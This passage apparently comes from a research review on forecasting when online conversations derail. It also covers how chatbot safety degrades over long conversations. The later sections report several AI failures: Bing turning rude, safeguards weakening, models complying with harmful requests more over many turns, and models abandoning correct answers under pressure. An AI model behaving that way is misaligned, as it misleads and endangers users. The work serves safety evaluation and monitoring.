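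The lead fell from 4.7 comments with CRAFT to 3.9 with Gemma2. CRAFT's lead may be longer because it raises alerts readily, rather than because it can predict further ahead. A forecaster that raises alerts readily will tend to raise them early, and CRAFT raised one in more than half of the calm conversations.

If 1 in 100 conversations in a real forum derailed and these error rates stayed the same, about 2% of Gemma2's alerts would be correct, much the same as for CRAFT.

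The choice of threshold mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Gemma2's accuracy was 71.0% with a tuned threshold and 67.4% with the default of 0.5, lower than that of a tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model. For the six best models, 28 of the 30 tuned thresholds were above 0.5, and the average was 0.65.

Tran and colleagues suspect that the training method is responsible. Some conversations get heated and then calm down, but a model trained only on the end of each conversation is trained mainly on the calm ending, so it has few examples of heated moments that pass. It then overestimates the risk when such a moment occurs in use, and a higher threshold partly corrects for this. Dynamic training was an attempt to fix the same mismatch between training and use.

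### Taking back an alert

Under the standard scoring rule, two forecasters that both raise a false alert at comment 2 get the same score, even if one lowers its estimate as the participants make up and the other never does. The difference matters for tools that show users a running estimate, because people trying to calm a discussion would want to see the estimate fall.

Tran and colleagues therefore introduced a metric called forecast recovery. A forecaster withdraws an alert if its estimate crosses the threshold at some point but is back below it at the last comment before the outcome. The withdrawal is correct if the conversation stays calm and incorrect if it derails. With CR correct withdrawals, IR incorrect ones and N test conversations:

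recovery = CR/N − IR/N

The hypothetical forecaster from the section on metrics raised an alert in 75 of 100 derailing conversations and 35 of 100 calm ones. If it later withdrew 14 of the 35 false alerts and 8 of the 75 correct ones, its recovery would be 14/200 − 8/200, or +3 percentage points.

Recovery is also equal to the accuracy a forecaster would have if only its last estimate counted, minus its accuracy under the standard rule. Under the standard rule, this forecaster is right about 140 of the 200 conversations, or 70%. If only its last estimate counted, the 14 correct withdrawals would become right answers and the 8 incorrect ones would become wrong answers, for a total of 146, or 73%. Its recovery is therefore 3 percentage points.

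On the enlarged ChangeMyView set, CRAFT had the highest recovery of all 13 models, at +4.9 points, compared with +2.9 for Mistral and +1.8 for Gemma2. But it also had the most false alerts to withdraw. It withdrew about 43% of them, while Gemma2 withdrew about 49% of a much smaller number. A high recovery score can therefore partly reflect a poor first forecast. The metric is more informative for models with similar error rates, such as Mistral and Gemma2. These two withdrew about the same number of false alerts, but Mistral withdrew fewer correct ones.

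Tran and colleagues used the new metric to revisit how much the earlier comments help, a question from the work on CRAFT. They gave two of the best models only the latest comment each time.

| Model | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without | Recovery with context | Recovery without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 67.9% | +1.1 | −3.5 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 68.7% | +1.8 | −4.7 |

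Without context, accuracy fell by only 1.0 points for DeBERTaV3 and 2.3 for Gemma2, while recovery fell by 4.6 and 6.5. The models often withdrew a correct alert, presumably because the latest comment was mild. Accuracy under the standard rule doesn't reflect this mistake. Adding recovery to accuracy gives the accuracy of the last estimate alone, which fell by 5.6 points for DeBERTaV3 and 8.8 for Gemma2. A forecaster can get most of what it needs for a first alert from single comments, but it needs the conversation history to judge whether the danger has passed.

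### Forecasting by writing the future

Language models are good at recognising an insult that has already been made but much worse at predicting one. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tried to turn prediction into recognition. They fine-tuned a language model to continue conversations, had it write several continuations of the same prefix, and based the forecast on what most of them contained. For example, if 7 out of 10 continuations include a personal attack, they forecast that the conversation will derail. They also experimented with steering the continuations by describing the social dynamics of each comment.

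The method beat the best previous results on standard English benchmarks, but in an easier version of the task. As Kim and colleagues point out, the forecaster makes a single prediction immediately before the final comment, so it has advance information about when the conversation ends. It makes no prediction at comment 2, when there is little evidence, and it has only one chance to raise a false alert. Tran and colleagues' recovery scores give a rough estimate of this advantage. If only the last prediction counted, Gemma2's accuracy would rise from 71.0% to 72.8% and Mistral's from 70.7% to 73.6%, with no improvement in the models.

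Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea on the full task. They simulated possible next comments and had Gemma2 estimate the risk after each one. Averaging these estimates gave an accuracy of 70.2%, and a majority vote gave 70.0%, compared with 70.9% for Gemma2 without simulation. Both methods also produced slightly more false positives. The simulations went only one comment ahead, so this isn't a full test of the 2025 method. The results suggest that simulated comments add little to the risk estimate, though Kim and colleagues had more success using them to decide when to delay an alert.

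### Prompting without training

All of these methods need labelled conversations for training, which a new or small community won't have. Such a community can instead describe the task to a general-purpose language model and ask for a forecast. The University of Tsukuba reports that Nonaka and Yoshida tried this in 2025 and found that language models without special training matched a trained forecaster and sometimes beat it.

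Olpadkar and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the Wikipedia dataset and the original ChangeMyView dataset. After each comment, they asked each model whether the conversation was derailing or would derail. They ignored any alert on the first comment, which is almost never hostile. Some prompts contained only instructions, others included up to 200 labelled examples, and some asked the model to reason before answering. The table shows the four main models, each with its best prompt, along with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The false positive rates were calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

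| Model | Wikipedia accuracy | Wikipedia FPR | Wikipedia lead | ChangeMyView accuracy | ChangeMyView FPR | ChangeMyView lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 50% | 3.3 | 63.7% | 61% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 66% | 3.9 | 56.4% | 81% | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 68% | 3.7 | 64.7% | 60% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.5% | 61% | 3.4 | 61.7% | 62% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8% | 89% | 4.0 | 51.0% | 97% | 5.4 |

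Olpadkar and colleagues conclude that prompting reaches state-of-the-art performance and gives earlier warnings than previous systems. However, their main metric is F1, which can be high even when a forecaster raises too many alerts. A forecaster that raised an alert in every conversation would score 66.7% on a balanced dataset. Llama 3.1 8B raised one in almost every ChangeMyView conversation and scored 67.0%, with the longest lead time in the table.

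GPT-4o's accuracy comes close to that of the fine-tuned Gemma2 on Wikipedia, where Tran and colleagues measured 69.2%. On the original ChangeMyView data, Gemma2 reached 71.9% with a false positive rate of 33.1%, well ahead of every prompted model. Most of the prompts asked for only true or false, so researchers could not raise a threshold when a model warned too readily. These models also date from 2024, and current ones might do considerably better.

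GPT-4o predicted derailment in a Wikipedia dispute where two editors warned each other that they might be blocked, and in a lively argument about screenshots of exit polls, but neither ended in an attack. It missed a derailment in a conversation that began with a polite, detailed discussion of whether a book was a reliable source. Olpadkar and colleagues think the models rely too much on the tone of the early comments and too little on how a disagreement builds up.

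### Moving to another community

GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss problems with it, is a good place to test whether any of this works elsewhere, because its discussions are full of technical language and words like "kill" and "dump" are usually harmless. *Toxicity Ahead* covers 159 threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. Most of the toxic threads came from discussions that moderators had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam. GPT-4o identified the toxic comments in these locked discussions, and two researchers checked them.

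The researchers also marked the comments where each toxic thread started to go wrong. The first of these typically came three comments before the first toxic one. Second-person words such as "you" appeared in 60.7% of the marked comments, compared with 43.9% of ordinary ones, and questions with words like "why" were also more common. Both patterns resemble the cues from the 2018 Wikipedia study. The most common cause of trouble, a tool that didn't work or an error message, was more specific to GitHub and accounted for 23% of threads.

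Their forecaster uses two prompts. The first instructs a language model to summarise how the participants are treating each other, including their aims, tactics, changes in tone and sources of tension, and to leave out all technical content. With the second, the model uses only this summary to estimate the probability that the thread will turn toxic.

With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and a threshold of 0.3, this method had an F1 of 0.901. It caught 137 of the 159 toxic threads and raised 8 false alerts, a false positive rate of about 4%. CRAFT's best F1 was 0.580, slightly below the 0.61 that a system would get by raising an alert on every thread.

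The task was easier than the one in Tran and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers left out 34 threads in which toxicity appeared without warning, so every toxic thread in the test had visible signs of trouble beforehand. The model also made only one prediction per thread, and for toxic threads this came just before the first toxic comment. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cut Qwen's F1 to 0.644. On an independent set of 308 threads, of which 65 were toxic, the best F1 was 0.797, which is a good result on new data, though these threads also came from GitHub.

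Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) ran a more direct test in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, training forecasters on one community and testing them on another. They compared RoBERTa-large, which learns only from text, with two models that also learn to recognise speech acts, meaning what a comment does, such as complaining, disagreeing or criticising. A sarcastic "you're right", for example, counts as disagreeing. One of these two models combines speech acts with the text, while the other bases its forecast mainly on speech acts. A language model labelled the speech acts in the training data, but the trained forecasters don't need these labels.

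The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all thresholds. Each is an average over several sizes of training set. Random guessing would score 50 on Wikipedia and ChangeMyView and about 23 on GitHub, where a smaller share of conversations derail.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Text and speech acts | Mainly speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
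| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 64.1 | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| ChangeMyView | Wikipedia | 65.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| GitHub | Wikipedia | 59.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| ChangeMyView | ChangeMyView | 66.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| Wikipedia | ChangeMyView | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| GitHub | ChangeMyView | 56.3 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| GitHub | GitHub | 57.2 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 41.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| ChangeMyView | GitHub | 42.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |

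Forecasters trained on Wikipedia conversations worked fairly well on ChangeMyView, and vice versa. The text-only model transferred much less well to GitHub, where it did better when trained on about 500 GitHub conversations than on up to 11,802 from ChangeMyView. Speech acts helped most in the transfer to GitHub. The version that relied on them most did best there, even though it was the weakest of the three when trained and tested on the same community. The speech acts in arguments seem to vary less between communities than the words do, which may also be why GitHub summaries without technical content worked well.

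Thresholds transferred to new data less well than the estimates did. When Yuan and colleagues trained the text-only model on GitHub and tested it on ChangeMyView, it still ranked conversations somewhat better than chance. But with the threshold chosen on GitHub, its F1, averaged over derailing and calm conversations, was 34.5%, compared with 33.3% for a forecaster that gives every conversation the same answer.

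## Deciding when to raise an alert, 2022 to 2026

A threshold turns an estimate into an alert, and the right threshold depends on what people do with the alert. In 2022, researchers at Cornell University gave CRAFT's estimates to people writing replies and to moderators.

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) presents ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView. When a user clicks "reply", CRAFT scores the discussion so far, and a box turns red if the risk is above 0.55. Every five seconds, CRAFT also scores the discussion with the user's draft included. A second box turns red if the draft raises the risk, or green if it lowers the risk in an already tense discussion.

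After a month with the tool, 47 users filled in a survey. Fourteen of them continued for two more months in a randomised experiment, in which ConvoWizard showed its warnings under about half of the posts and scored the rest without showing them. The researchers compared 334 replies written with the warnings switched on to 334 written with them switched off, matched by user and estimated risk.

In risky discussions, people who saw a warning spent an average of 190 seconds on a reply, compared with 174 seconds for those who didn't. They also wrote more formally, and 20.4% of their sentences were questions, up from 15.3%. None of these measures changed significantly in discussions that CRAFT classified as safe. The estimated risk tended to rise slightly as people wrote without warnings and to fall slightly as they wrote with them.

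The fall in risk is hard to interpret, because users could see the score they were trying to lower. One described rewording a reply until it "stopped showing up orange", and thought the reworded replies were usually too wishy-washy to change anyone's mind. The study didn't measure whether the discussions went better. In the survey, 19 of the 35 people who had seen the reply box change said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. The participants had volunteered for a study of civility, so they were probably more receptive than most users.

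### The cost of false alerts

Of 47 users, 29 (61.7%) said the tool had wrongly criticised a draft at least "sometimes", while 34.1% gave the same answer about missed tension. Only nine of the 29 chose "often" or "very often", so "common" is a generous description of the false positives.

The survey only partly supports the conclusion Kim and colleagues draw from this figure, that users saw false alerts as the most significant shortcoming. When respondents could choose up to three improvements that mattered most, 23 wanted explanations of the warnings, 18 wanted the tool to catch more tense discussions or drafts, and 17 wanted fewer false alerts. Still, false alerts can make people ignore correct ones. One user complained that "everything was in danger of tension", and another stopped paying much attention to the reply box because its verdict kept changing.

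Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) and had them try a live list of discussions ranked by CRAFT's estimate of risk. The discussions came from eight talk pages likely to attract conflict, including those for Donald Trump and global warming. An arrow beside each discussion showed whether the latest comment had raised or lowered the estimated risk.

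The administrators used the list to decide which discussions to read. One would start with the highest scores, while another would open a discussion if its score was rising and skip it if it was falling. All nine liked the idea of watching risky discussions and stepping in at the right moment, but there are too many to watch by hand. One administrator knew of 60 to 65 that were always at risk.

Wikipedia doesn't allow administrators to sanction anyone for something that hasn't happened yet. When they step in early, they do so informally by joining the discussion, addressing both sides' concerns in a neutral comment, or reminding people of the rules. One administrator had found informal intervention ineffective because editors assume that an outside administrator is preparing to punish them. Another would trust a tool that highlighted a heated discussion but not one that recommended blocking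 someone.

A ranked list needs no threshold, and a false positive takes only the time the moderator spends reading the discussion. Acting on a false positive does more harm, and Schluger and colleagues warn that it could, at worst, shut down a civil conversation. Their interviews lasted about an hour each, so they show how moderators would like to use forecasts but not whether forecasts reduce the number of attacks.

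A commercial version appeared the same year, when the neighbourhood network Nextdoor (2022) began showing users in the United States a reminder before they commented in a thread that its model predicted would become heated. Nextdoor's announcement gives no error rates. Its figure of 34% for how often people edited or withheld a post or comment after a reminder refers to older reminders, which respond to offensive language already in a draft.

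### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a timely warning has a benefit B and a false alert has a cost C. If the forecaster had only one chance to warn, a warning would be worthwhile on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

The threshold is 1/3 if a false alert does half as much harm as a timely warning does good, and 2/3 if it does twice as much. A moderator who only uses alerts to choose what to read can therefore set a much lower threshold than would suit a tool that interrupts people.

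But this formula does not account for what the next comment might reveal, so Kim and colleagues treat deciding whether to warn as a separate step from estimating the risk. They began by studying how people make that decision.

### Nine people and 84 conversations

Nine university students played a game using discussions from ChangeMyView. They saw one comment at a time and could either reveal the next comment or raise an alert. To win, they had to raise an alert before a personal attack or reach the end of a discussion that had none. After four practice discussions, each student played two rounds of ten discussions, half of which ended in an attack. They learned after each discussion whether they had been right. Both rounds used the same 84 discussions, but no student saw the same one twice. Some discussions went to more than one student within a round.

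In the second round, the students raised false alerts in 15.6% of calm discussions, compared with 36.2% for the fine-tuned Gemma2 forecaster on the same sample. But they also missed more attacks, so their accuracy was similar to the model's, at about 70%. The students caught 55.6% of attacks, while Gemma2 catches about three-quarters on the full test set. In the first round, the students' accuracy was 62.2%, and they raised false alerts in 24.4% of calm discussions.

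Each round had only 45 attempts at calm discussions, so 15.6% means seven false alerts. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 29%, even before accounting for the fact that the same nine people made all the decisions. People probably raise fewer false alerts than the model, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The scores alone also don't show that people have a better strategy, because anyone can reduce false alerts by being stricter. On the full test set, raising Gemma2's threshold enough to cut its false positive rate to 16.6% leaves its recall at 49.8%. The students' recall was about six points higher, a difference of fewer than three of the 45 attacks.

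Kim and colleagues checked Gemma2's estimate at the moments when people raised alerts, to see whether their strategy differed from the model's. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.72 when the model raised its own alerts, so people weren't simply waiting for higher risk. They seemed to avoid raising alerts when a conversation was about to calm down. The estimate fell after the next comment for 24% of people's alerts, compared with 61% of the model's.

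The comparison method accounts for part of both differences. Gemma2 can raise an alert only when its estimate is above the threshold, while people can do so at any estimate. An unusually high estimate also tends to be followed by a lower one, because some of the peak was error. A fairer comparison uses only the model's false alerts. The estimate fell after 71.6% of these overall, and after 78.6% of those where people chose to wait. This fits the idea that people can sense when an argument will cool down, but the difference and the sample are both small.

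### The deferral rule

Kim and colleagues built a system that tries to make the same judgement by simulating what might come next:

1. Gemma2 estimates the risk after each comment. If the estimate doesn't exceed the threshold, there is no alert.
2. If it does, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ChangeMyView discussions, writes ten possible next replies.
3. Gemma2 estimates the risk again after each simulated reply. A reply counts as calm if this estimate doesn't exceed the threshold.
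4. If more than seven replies are calm, the system waits for the next real comment. Otherwise, it raises an alert.

If c_t is the number of calm replies simulated after comment t, the system raises an alert when:

p_t > T and c_t ≤ 7

The invented discussion used earlier to explain scoring had a threshold of 0.6. The estimated risk was 0.65 after comment 3, 0.50 after comment 4, 0.55 after comment 5, and 0.70 after comment 6. If eight of the ten replies simulated after comment 3 are calm, the system waits, because eight is more than seven. The estimate then falls below the threshold after comment 4.

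After comment 6, the system simulates ten new replies. Only five are calm this time, so it raises an alert. If comment 7 is an attack, the alert is still in time, but the lead is 1 instead of 4. If comment 7 is an apology, the alert is a false positive, as it would have been without the rule. If eight replies had been calm again after comment 6, the system would not have raised an alert. That would be a miss if comment 7 were an attack and a true negative if it were an apology.

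In one real debate about Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships, a user asks another whether they think people shouldn't be allowed to call him creepy. Gemma2's estimate rises to 0.65, enough for an alert, but nine of the ten simulated replies are calm, so the system doesn't raise one. The question turns out to be a genuine request for clarification, and the discussion stays civil.

In a debate about Christianity, one user tells another that a comment adds nothing to the discussion. The estimate is again 0.65 with nine calm replies, so the system waits. The other user rewrites the comment more politely but ends with a sarcastic "There, that better?", an ending that none of the simulated replies had. The estimate falls to 0.47 and stays below the threshold until moderators remove a hostile comment two comments later. The system correctly predicted that the estimate would fall after the next comment,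 but it failed to predict that the discussion would turn hostile.

### How much the rule helps

The table shows results on the enlarged ChangeMyView dataset, averaged over five training runs. Random deferral waits about as often as the system does on the training data, but at randomly chosen moments. The matched threshold is used without deferral. The researchers chose it using the test data so that its false positive rate would equal the deferral rule's.

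| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 with its usual threshold | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| Gemma2 with the deferral rule | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Gemma2 with random deferral | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% | 3.8 |
| Gemma2 with a matched threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% | 3.7 |

The rule reduces false positives by more than a fifth without changing accuracy. But recall falls by almost exactly as much as the false positive rate, so in 100 calm discussions and 100 that derail, there would be about eight fewer false alerts and eight more missed attacks. That could be a worthwhile trade-off for a tool like ConvoWizard, where false alerts annoy people.

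The matched threshold is a better baseline for measuring what the simulations add. At the same false positive rate, the deferral rule's accuracy is 0.9 percentage points higher and its recall is 1.6 points higher, so it catches about 30 more of the roughly 1,960 discussions in the test set that derail. Raising the threshold, without any simulations, would therefore achieve most of the reduction in false alerts.

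This small advantage looks fairly consistent. Kim and colleagues tried every cut-off from one to nine calm replies, and the rule was always 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than a threshold with a similar false positive rate. However, the nine comparisons use the same trained models and test discussions, so they aren't independent. Accuracy also varied between training runs by about as much as the advantage.

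With a cut-off of nine, the system waits only if all ten replies are calm. Accuracy is then 71.2%, recall is 73.9% and the false positive rate is 31.5%. Users can choose between fewer false alerts and fewer missed attacks just by changing the cut-off.

The rule would still produce mostly false alerts if derailment were rare. If 1 in 100 discussions derailed, it would raise the share of correct alerts only from about 2.2% to 2.5%.

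### What the simulations can anticipate

The simulations help the system choose when to wait, since deferring at random is less accurate and leaves more false alerts. When the system waited, Gemma2's estimate fell after the next real comment 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% after an ordinary alert. But Gemma2 also scores the simulated replies, so this mainly shows that the system can predict Gemma2's next estimate. No human raters judged the tension, so it is unclear whether the people involved were calming down.

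The wording of the replies offers some separate evidence. Phrases such as "people like you" and "not sure why you" were more typical of replies that followed an alert. Replies after the system had waited more often contained phrases that soften a claim or clarify a term, such as "would argue that" or "use the word". This resembles the contrast between "you" and hedges in the 2018 Wikipedia study.

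The rule did worse on Wikipedia. The false positive rate fell only from 36.7% to 35.3%, while recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6%. A fixed threshold chosen on the test data did better on both, with a false positive rate of 33.5% and a recall of 72.6%. Kim and colleagues list an accuracy of 69.2% for the rule, slightly below the original 69.4%, but their recall and false positive rate imply about 68.2%. They attribute the weak result to the dataset's strict filtering, which left few heated moments that people could recover from.

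Looking only one comment ahead also limits the rule, as the debate about Christianity showed. Simulating ten replies to each of the ten replies would take 100 more simulations, and a third step would take another 1,000. Writing a few longer continuations would take less computation, and would resemble the use of imagined futures in jailbreak forecasting. The rule can also only delay an alert. Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could raise one before the current estimate reaches the threshold if the simulated replies escalate quickly.

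### Other ways to choose the moment

Researchers can train a rule instead of writing one by hand. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) does this for failures in dialogues and in AI agents' tasks. Its training objective rewards a correct prediction and penalizes each step of delay, with an adjustable weight on accuracy. A tuned threshold performs well on this objective, but the trained rule can also use information beyond the current score. Kim and colleagues, whose rule does not explicitly penalize delay, see a trained rule as a natural next step.

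*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a single threshold for a model's output and focuses on choosing one that provably limits the monitor's errors. This makes the error rates more predictable, but the monitor cannot treat a brief spike differently from a lasting one.

A simple way to ignore passing spikes is to require several high scores in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tests this on individual tokens in a model's replies, requiring 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flags before an alarm. Longer runs filter out isolated flags, so the threshold can be lower for the same 5% limit on false alarms. The lower threshold flags more tokens before a failure, but the first alarm comes no earlier because it can't sound until the run is complete.

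## How model behaviour changes over many turns, 2023 to 2026

The forecasters described so far learned from arguments between people. Concern about long conversations with a model began separately, after Microsoft added a chat mode to Bing in February 2023. Within a week, some users were getting rude or off-topic replies. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive, or let users provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft soon limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, explaining in *Updates to Chat* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". Only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but users still complained. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that the limits soon rose to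 6 turns per session and 60 per day.

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

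OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many failures remain.

### Fading instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompt over a long dialogue. When two copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other, their behaviour drifted significantly within eight rounds.

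The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on new messages leaves less for the rest of the context, including the system prompt. The researchers found that the system prompt's share falls as the dialogue grows, which they called attention decay. They also showed mathematically, for an idealised model, that the range of possible outputs widens over time.

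The proposed remedy, split-softmax, boosts attention to the system prompt while the model is running and needs no retraining. It gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than two alternatives. This result gives the explanation some support, but boosting attention could help even if something else had caused the drift. LLaMA-2-70B is several generations old, so the eight-round figure is mainly of historical interest.

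### More turns or more risk per turn

Longer conversations can contain more failures even if the earlier turns don't make the next one riskier, because each turn is another chance to fail.

The quantity that separates them is the hazard, the probability that a failure occurs at this turn, given that none has occurred before. If T is the turn of the first failure, the hazard at turn t is:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

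The chance of getting through n turns without a failure is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

With a constant hazard of 1% per turn, the chance of at least one failure in 30 turns is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, even though turn 30 is no riskier than turn 1.

A limit like Microsoft's lowers the risk per turn only if conversation history raises the hazard. With a constant 1% hazard, a five-turn session has a 4.9% chance of a failure. But a user who needs 30 turns will open six sessions, and the chance of at least one failure across them is 26%, the same as in one 30-turn session. Likewise, if every conversation had the same constant hazard, a forecaster could learn nothing from early messages about which ones will fail.

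Published failure rates often mix the two claims. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models playing companion characters in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose by 9.9 percentage points from one turn to three, by 5.4 points from three to five, and by 3.1 points from five to seven. These increases would shrink even if the risk of a first unsafe reply stayed the same at every turn, because fewer conversations would be left to fail.

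In *TAF-MED* (2026), users who say they plan to treat themselves ask for medical guidance over three turns. The paper reports the counts needed to calculate the hazard itself, which is shown in the last column below. For turns 2 and 3, that column covers only conversations in which the first reply was fully safe.

| Turn | Unsafe replies, all 4,000 conversations | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
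| 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 16.6% |

The hazard doubles and then falls to well below where it started. Much of this may be due to the user's questions rather than the conversation history. At turn 2, after a safe first reply, 79.9% of replies were unsafe when the user compared themselves with other people, compared with 21.5% when the user asked about getting the medicine.

A falling hazard can also be misleading, because the average drops as the riskiest conversations fail first, even if no conversation becomes safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 10% per turn and the other half a constant 1%. The average hazard is 5.5% at turn 1 but about 2.2% at turn 21, since most of the risky conversations have failed by then.

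### Changing only the history

A cleaner test keeps the final message fixed and changes something earlier. *DailySafe* does this with 60 everyday situations, keeping the model's earlier replies identical too. In one, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the height of the user's vehicle as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17.2% of trials when the earlier message made it dangerous and in 85.0% when it didn't. Across four models, the gap between these two rates was 64 to 72 percentage points.

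Conversation history clearly affects the next reply, but in this test it made the models more careful when they had reason to be. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) looked for harmful effects. They gave three open models two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 85–100% of first replies safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

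The simulated user's messages became milder over the same period, and more of them were rated safe. The replies did not recover, as they should have if only the latest message mattered. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier requests and concessions stay in the context and make further compliance more likely. They also acknowledge that a message rated safe can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly. For example, a request to continue is harmful if the previous answer was harmful.

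These rates include replies after the first failure, so they aren't hazards. If a model never recovered from its first failure, the safe share would decline steadily even with a constant hazard. The decline also slowed considerably. For Llama 3.2 3B on one request, the safe share fell from 100% to 61% over the first six replies. At that pace it would have been below 1% by the fifty-first reply, but it was 44%. The result is decent evidence that conversation history affects later replies once a model has started to comply, and weaker evidence that a long, uneventful conversation makes the first failure more likely.

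### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's relapse. It treats a conversation that stops before any failure as "censored", which means the conversation counts as evidence of safety up to its last turn and as no evidence either way after that.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation begins with a factual question that the model answers correctly. Up to eight follow-up messages then press it to change its answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?", claiming expertise or pretending to agree with a wrong answer. The event is the model's first wrong answer, and conversations without a wrong answer by the eighth follow-up are censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

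The researchers turned each message into an embedding and measured how far the conversation had moved. With e_t as the embedding of the user's message at turn t, c_t as the embedding of the whole conversation up to that turn, and cos as a similarity score that equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, the measures are:

- Prompt-to-prompt drift, the change from the user's last message: 1 − cos(e_(t−1), e_t)
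- Context-to-prompt drift, the distance between the conversation so far and the new message: 1 − cos(c_(t−1), e_t)
- Cumulative drift, the sum of all the prompt-to-prompt drift up to turn t

They fed these measures into several statistical models, along with message length, subject, difficulty and the name of the language model. A Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn:

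h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the x values are the features and the β values are their estimated effects. An accelerated failure time model instead assumes that features stretch or shrink the time until failure, so a factor of 0.5 halves that time.

Abrupt changes between messages sharply raised the risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the Cox model estimated that a one-unit increase in prompt-to-prompt drift multiplies the hazard by about 4.7, and the other approach estimated that it cuts the time to failure to about 15% of what it would otherwise be. Cumulative drift had the opposite effect, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

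The two findings may not hold generally. The follow-ups come from eight fixed templates, so the distance between two consecutive messages largely reflects which templates they used. An "abrupt change" may just mean that the new message is a particularly persuasive challenge.

The protective effect of cumulative drift could come from selection, as in the example with two kinds of conversation. Conversations that have survived several abrupt changes are disproportionately ones in which the model was sure of its answer. Cumulative drift also grows with every turn, so longer conversations tend to have more of it. This is a particular problem for the accelerated failure time models, whose inputs summarise each conversation as a whole. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. The paper describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the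 most cumulative drift, and reports a median survival of 4.2 turns for that group, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

The models predicted the order of failures well. Their main score, the C-index, is similar to AUROC and measures the chance that, of two conversations, the one with the higher predicted risk fails first. The best accelerated failure time models scored 0.874 and the basic Cox model 0.861. However, one model's average squared error at the eighth turn was 0.000, which is implausibly low and suggests that information about the outcome leaked into the inputs or the scoring.

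Li, Krishnan and Padman also built a forecaster. After each turn, it estimates the chance of a failure within the next two:

risk(t) = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

On 140 test conversations, the forecaster raised an alert before 76% of the failures, with a median lead of two turns, and in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. A simple threshold on drift had rates of 62% and 32%. The forecaster's recall is about the same as the fine-tuned Gemma2's on ChangeMyView, with far fewer false alerts. But its inputs include which model is answering and how hard the question is, so part of its forecast is available before the user applies any pressure. About 63% of the test conversations failed. If only 1% did and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

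Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, show more directly how hazards change with time. They ran 84,540 episodes of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which a model can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. In half of the conditions, only the step number changes from step to step. Those conditions are unlike a real conversation but useful for studying duration.

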